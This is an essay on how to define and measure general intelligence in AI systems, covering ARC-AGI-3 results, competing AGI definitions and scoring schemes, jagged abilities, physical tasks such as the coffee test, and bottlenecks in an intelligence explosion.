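Some of this rise came from the software around the models. The foundation's standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it went. In one game, leading models had solved at most the first level under the standard setup, while GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with the two settings enabled.

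ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for Astra, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for later models.

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and behind it in the second. The standard setup treats all models alike, but it is like testing people who are allowed to remember only what they have written down. The second column is probably a better guide to what the models can learn, but the differences between models there are too small to show much about which one learns best.

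High scores show an ability to learn only if the tests are new to the system. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the first two versions of ARC no longer tested this ability reliably. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used ARC's usual numbering of the colours while solving a puzzle, although its instructions had not mentioned it. Specialised systems can also make progress on such puzzles. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's warning about chess therefore applies to his own puzzles too, since developers who know what kind of test to expect can build a system for it.

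To make this harder, the foundation kept most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 private and made them differ from the public ones. Help designed for one game also carried over poorly to others. Software that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra scored nearly perfectly on private games without any software made for the test, which is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games.

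Astra's performance on the games is much weaker evidence about other kinds of learning. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The designers also kept the controls simple and set no time limit on moves, because they wanted to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes. The games therefore leave out most of what makes a towel hard to fold. Even among language tasks, Dhar and colleagues found that models with better scores on the first two versions did not reliably rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The models they studied are now old, and votes may reward a pleasant style as well as ability.

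### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues say that Carlsen is not objectively good at chess. Programs beat him easily, and such programs are no longer especially hard to write. We call him good because we compare him with other people, who are worse. One of the four researchers, Yann LeCun, is a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and has long argued that human intelligence is specialised.

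Goldfeder and colleagues reject two reasons for calling human intelligence general. The first is that an ordinary adult can do many different things, such as understanding what they see, planning and walking. They reply that evolution prepared us for these tasks, and that the same adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that a person can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reply that Magnus Carlsen specialised in chess as far as any human has, and a laptop still plays much better than he does.

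Chollet, who also thinks human abilities are specialised, gives an example. When people look at a map with a few towns, they quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest possible. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining town.

Hassabis and Musk answer that brains are general in the way a computer is universal, given enough time and memory. A patient person with enough paper could carry out Stockfish's calculations by hand. At one position a minute, the person would need about 133 years to examine as many positions as Stockfish did in one second of its 2017 match against AlphaZero.

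Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. One illustration is a rule that gives a yes or a no to every possible set of answers to 60 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^60 sets of answers, so writing down a typical rule of this kind takes 2^60 bits, or about 10^18. A brain that could store 10^16 bits would be a hundred times too small to hold it.

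However, nearly all of these rules are patternless lists, which a machine, too, could learn only by storing them. They don't help us compare a person with a chimpanzee or with Stockfish. Yudkowsky considers it a fallacy to argue that people's ability to learn much more than chimpanzees is unremarkable because no mind is perfectly general. Goldfeder and colleagues also say Chollet contradicts himself by calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense". But "general" can describe a broad ability that still has limits.

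Hassabis and Musk's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. Apart from its limited memory, every laptop is a universal computer, even one that runs only Stockfish. A program that tried every possible rule in turn would also learn anything learnable if it had unlimited time. Differences between minds appear only when time and data are limited, so a useful standard would measure how much a mind can learn within those limits.

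Goldfeder and colleagues largely agree. They want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and could also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's idea, and someone again has to decide which tasks are important.

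### One ability to learn, or several?

Speed of learning can be measured per game or per hour, and the two measures can rank learners differently. If Carlsen had played ten games a day for thirty years, he would have played about 110,000. AlphaZero played 44 million, 400 times as many, in nine hours. Carlsen learned more from each game, although AlphaZero learned more in each hour. Carlsen also had books and coaches, while AlphaZero had thousands of specialised processors.

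Chollet recognised this problem in 2019, when he listed computing power, time, energy and risk as other resources that a learner might use efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency only by the number of moves, which its designers call an "opinionated decision". On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. The count doesn't measure how much a player thinks between moves.

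Astra learns more efficiently than people when efficiency is measured in moves, but less efficiently when it is measured in dollars. Its run with its developer's setup cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. The electricity to power a person's brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

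Which learner is faster can also depend on the level of skill required. One apprentice might fold half their towels properly after ten minutes and never improve, while another takes an hour to get that far but folds 95% properly after a week. The first learns faster if half is good enough.

Dhar and colleagues doubt that evaluating a machine requires assuming an underlying ability. They imagine three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One tries to give the robot a general "athletic intelligence" that would make it skilled at all three, but fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The story does not settle much, since it assumes that the demands conflict. Real tasks may conflict, depend on the same underlying abilities or be unrelated, and researchers can find out which by training a machine on one kind of task and testing it on another.

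### From text and video to physical tasks

If understanding text and video requires enough of the same abilities as handling objects, a machine trained on text and video should learn to handle objects more easily. LeCun's team at Meta, where he then worked, tested part of this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of a scene. They then gave it less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, from which it learned how the arm's movements change the camera image.

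The team tested the system in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Given a picture of the desired result, it predicted the effects of many possible movements and chose the ones predicted to bring the scene closest to the picture. It picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is a simple task compared with laundry, but 62 hours is very little experience for a robot.

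The comparisons by Figure and Sunday give clearer evidence of what recordings contribute. Prior training on recordings of people greatly improved both companies' robots in unfamiliar places. But those recordings show people using their hands, often for household work, so they are much closer to the robot's task than a novel or a chess manual.

Text and ordinary web pictures are a harder test of whether training on one kind of data helps with another. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on robot data together with captioned pictures and questions about images, then trained another version without the web material. The second version was worse at following instructions about kinds of object that were missing from the robot data, but its success at chores in unfamiliar rooms was not clearly different. The web material had mostly taught the robot to identify objects and had taught it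 much less about how to handle them.

GPT-6 Astra's trials with a robot arm fit this pattern. The model could put a block into a bowl but rarely got a puzzle piece into its slot. So far, recognising objects and deciding where the hand should go are skills that carry over better than controlling what happens when the hand touches something.

Training can make a robot far more useful in new homes without making it more intelligent by Chollet's measure, which counts knowledge from earlier training among the robot's priors. Figure's model succeeded nearly seven times as often with recordings as without them. If nothing else in the formula had changed, its score would have risen only if the relevant information it had received grew by a smaller factor. The recordings also made strangers' homes more familiar to it, which reduces the generalisation difficulty and lowers the score further.

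## Do today's AI systems have general intelligence?

Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026). Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises claims about AI, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, recounts the exchange and sides with Huang. Forrester had published its own standard for AGI in August 2025, and Astra met the lowest level, "competent AGI". But that level only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is closer to what most people mean by narrow AI.

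Whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) can matter commercially. Under an agreement of October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and a panel of experts was to check any claim that it had. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the question of how the panel would decide. The panel would need to determine which tasks count and whether strength at some can make up for weakness at others.

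### The case that language models already qualify

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require both breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. A pocket calculator fails for lack of breadth, and so would Stockfish.

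Chen and colleagues then drop requirements that people don't meet either, since nobody knows everything or can do every cognitive task. They also don't require a general intelligence to work like a human brain or to surpass people. They sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. Johnson, writing for the researchers' university, describes the first as basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third consists of revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. Evidence for the first includes a March 2025 experiment in which people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

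In their view, no single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates, as it does when we judge other people by what they say and do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to this comparison in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. An enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation would pass any written test without being intelligent. We trust behaviour as a sign of intelligence in people partly because we know they have brains like ours and no table to consult.

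Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't define intelligence, but his lookup table is less useful for judging real machines. If a conversation has 100 words and each could be any of 10,000, there are 10^400 possible conversations, and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A real system that copes with new conversations must therefore be doing something other than looking them up. Maudlin replies that the table's size is irrelevant. That is true of his argument about what intelligence is, but the size matters a great deal to what we should infer about a particular machine.

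In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) makes the related objection that we have no explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence, but we do have one for language models, because we know that their developers trained them to predict the next piece of text. This seems to confuse how a model was trained with what it learned. We know exactly how Stockfish works, and it is still strong at chess. Likewise, people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

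Some of the replies in Nature are weaker. One objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but someone like Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, would call the faster learner more intelligent. The answer therefore assumes a definition of intelligence that Chollet rejects. Another objection is that models form no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi could be intelligent even if it only answered when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this dismisses the objection too quickly, because one could reasonably hold that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations.

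*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "AGI" now often suggests a machine that could replace people at most work. Someone could accept that a model handles a wide range of tasks and still deny that it could replace people in this way.

### Hands, kitchens and the coffee test

Chen and colleagues regard requiring an intelligent system to have a body as a bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not diminish when he could communicate only through text and synthesised speech. They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

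Hawking kept his general intelligence after losing control of his body, but he grew up walking and handling things, so his example doesn't show that a mind could acquire general intelligence without a body. Conner adds that people who insist on a body often really care about the ability to act, see what happens and adjust. Ma (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, separates this ability from having a body. Ma argues that an intelligent agent needs motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and that it could have all four in a purely digital environment.

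Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, argues that if AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and controlling one's hands is one of those tasks, then a system that can't do it is missing something by the definition's own standard. It is odd to call this complaint biased towards humans when the definition itself refers to humans. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, or that "almost all" leaves room for the gap, but either reply involves choosing which tasks count.

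The coffee test, by contrast, requires physical ability. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and the coffee machine, work out which buttons to press, and avoid spilling the water. A language model without a robot fails this test, whatever it can prove or write. Household robots have begun to manage single chores in strangers' homes, but the robot maker Sunday says its robot is still learning to make coffee.

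Wozniak's test requires both knowing what has to happen in a kitchen and being able to control a hand. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* asks whether an AI would count as AGI if it could direct chefs but needed a human to do the cooking. A similar change to Wozniak's test would separate the two abilities. A person who knows nothing about coffee could wear a camera and follow the model's instructions. Hawking could have passed this version. If a model passed it but failed the original, saying that it had the knowledge but not the physical control would be more informative than ruling on whether it was generally intelligent.

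### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace such verdicts with a number. They define an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. To measure this, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the hierarchy of human abilities that grew out of Carroll's work. They select ten broad abilities, adapt tests from human psychology for each, and give each ability 10% of the total score.

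| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing memories because neither kept what it learned in one session for the next. They scored low for retrieving memories partly because they made up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so Astra and the latest versions of Claude have no official score under the definition.

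GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in the table and the same on the other three, so it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted, as long as each counts for something.

The weights don't matter at the top of the scale either, because a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks for every ability. Each ability can earn at most 10%, so strength in mathematics can make up for a poor memory only up to that limit.

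Between those extremes, the score depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. Three of the ten abilities concern memory. If they counted as one, leaving eight equal abilities, GPT-5 would score about 65%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and the sense of touch, to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Adding those two to the original ten, with a zero for each, would lower GPT-5's score to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

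They also warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the scores are combined. For scores s₁ to sₙ, his formula is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give a lower result when scores are uneven. For example, scores of 90 and 10 average 50 when p = 1 but 18 when p = −1. Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (its total in the first version of the definition) to 24%.

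The result depends heavily on what number replaces GPT-5's zero for memory. The calculation doesn't work with a zero, so Fourati uses one millionth. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's result from 24% to about 36%, although no one could tell the two levels of memory apart in practice. His method shows clearly that GPT-5's abilities were unbalanced, but the exact penalty is as much a matter of choice as the equal weights.

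More fundamentally, the tests may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that decades of research on people can't establish that they do. For example, repeating a long list of digits shows something about a person's working memory, but it may show very little about a model's if the list is still in its input.

Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, expects the gaps to close soon. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that most of the remaining work was ordinary research and engineering. He forecasts a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. But a system could score 95% with full marks for nine abilities and half marks for storing memories, and a person who forgot half of what they learned at work would struggle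 to keep their job.

### Separating breadth from depth

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI. They classify systems by how well they perform and, separately, by whether they do so on a narrow set of tasks or a wide range of non-physical ones, without adding abilities together.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
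| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Stockfish, a chess engine, is superhuman but narrow. *AGI Defined* reports that Morris and colleagues classed the large models of the time as "emerging AGI", meaning general but weak. Their scheme puts chess engines and chatbots in separate columns, narrow and general, so nobody has to say which is more intelligent.

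The weighting of tasks matters again, though, when deciding a general system's level. A "competent AGI" must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, so whether a system qualifies depends on which tasks are listed. A system that writes software superbly but gives poor legal advice could pass on a list with many programming tasks and fail on one with many legal tasks.

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, count movement as a kind of output in their profile of ten faculties, alongside speech and text, so the profile can include physical skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes. They suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of their human sample. Yet only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten if people's scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5. A machine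 could fail this standard and still be more evenly capable than most people.

### Mitchell on jagged ability

Melanie Mitchell argues that such comparisons with people are unreliable because AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on similar ones. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she gives a word problem from researchers at Apple as an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are small. How many does he have? The answer is 190, because the small ones still count. In 2025 the researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like the kiwis' size.

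She gives several reasons why high scores mislead. A model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. One program for diagnosing skin cancer had partly learned to look for rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant growths. And people who write exams for humans, such as the bar exam, assume that candidates have not memorised much of the internet.

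Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This can be true even though language models' benchmark scores are strongly correlated. The correlations mean that a model that beats other models at one task tends to beat them at others, but they don't measure how any model compares with people. Every model could be superhuman at calculus and still be easily confused by an irrelevant detail in a word problem, such as the size of the kiwis being counted, even if the best model beat the others at both.

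Models have since gone far beyond olympiad problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released the proof on 20 November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

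Two of Mitchell's explanations can't apply here. Claude could not have memorised a proof that nobody had written, and it could not have been right for the wrong reasons, because a computer checked every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) confirmed this check. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect results on private games it had never seen are further evidence that recent models can cope with unfamiliar problems.

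However, the proof widens the gap between what AI does best and whatever it still does badly, so AI's abilities remain jagged. Astra succeeded at games but rarely got a puzzle piece into its slot. Mitchell's examples come from older models, and current ones may no longer fail on them, but her general description still fits.

### One proof and one failed chore

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that, because of this unevenness, sceptics can't use one bizarre failure to show that a system lacks general intelligence, and enthusiasts can't use one impressive result, such as a high IQ score, to show that it has a broad range of humanlike abilities.

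The Riemann proof is overwhelming evidence of Claude's mathematical ability, but it does not by itself show that Claude is general. Hofstadter thought that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and narrow programs later did it. Narrow systems have also made mathematical discoveries. DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero found faster ways to multiply matrices and could do nothing else. The main evidence that Claude is general is that people also use it to write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about their gardens.

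For the first half, imagine that a language model controlling a robot arm tries to fold a towel and drops it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model has general intelligence should change by this factor:

chance of failure if it has general intelligence / chance of failure if it does not

Suppose that a general intelligence new to this arm would fail 60% of the time, and a system without general intelligence 90% of the time. Someone who began 50% confident that the system has general intelligence should then be 40% confident after one dropped towel. Ten independent failures at different tasks would bring the same person below 2%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's lesson therefore applies to single results, but a long run of failures can be strong evidence.

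Repeated failures add much evidence only if they have different causes. If the arm has a weak grip, ten dropped objects are hardly more informative than one. Anthropic found that a model's robotics score depends as much on the robot's body and the way the model controls it as on the model itself. A person could help separate these causes by trying to fold the towel with the same arm and cameras. If the person also dropped it, the failure would be evidence about the arm. If the person folded it easily, the model would be missing a skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues could not attribute its failure to actuators and sensors.

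The leading models have general intelligence if that only means being able to handle or learn a wide range of tasks. They do not match people at everything, and the clearest gap is in everyday physical competence. Marcus was right to ask for a definition, because Huang's announcement was true if general intelligence means breadth but false if it means matching people at everything.

### Superintelligence without a single scale

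The original argument for an intelligence explosion does not need a single scale of intelligence, though Kelly thought that fears of machines smarter than humans would lose their meaning without one. I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. A machine can be better than people at every activity without those activities being combined into one score. The rest of the argument depends only on designing machines, and a system could be superb at that but very bad at handling towels.

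Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research by itself, and from AI that could create a pandemic or mount sophisticated cyberattacks. They say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A government worried about these dangers should measure the particular abilities involved, because a system with a low overall score could still have them.

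But AI research itself requires several abilities, including programming, choosing experiments and interpreting results. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and AI progress may be limited in the same way. If a generation of AI took eight months of programming and four months of experiments to build, and each new generation halved the programming time but couldn't shorten the experiments, every generation would still take more than four months.

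| Generation | Programming | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Second | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Third | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 1 month | 4 months | 5 months |

Progress speeds up, but no generation takes less than four months. If each generation halved both times, the totals would be 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations would fit into two years, which would be an explosion. The two cases differ only in whether the slowest part of the work also speeds up.

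A weak ability limits a system's overall performance only if nothing can substitute for it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers give models very long inputs because the models can't store memories. They consider this workaround fragile, expensive and unsuited to tasks that last for weeks, but it has let models do work that would seem impossible given their memory score. Researchers might likewise replace slow experiments with smaller ones. People can also supply the missing skill, as the chefs do in the example of the AI that can't cook, although progress would then be limited by how fast people work.

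Scott Alexander's dispute with a critic on LessWrong bears on the graphs that often accompany forecasts of machine intelligence, in which a single line climbs past a mouse, a village idiot and Einstein. Alexander's view supports drawing such a line for language models, but it is not obvious where the critic's self-driving car would go on it.

A graph with a separate line for each ability would avoid the problem. Each line would cross the human level at its own date. Machines passed that level at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, but they have yet to pass it at folding laundry if speed counts. A machine would dominate people only when one system had passed the human level on every line, so the date would depend on the last ability to cross rather than on an average. Forecasters could debate that date without having to agree on how much weight to give laundry folding relative to chess.
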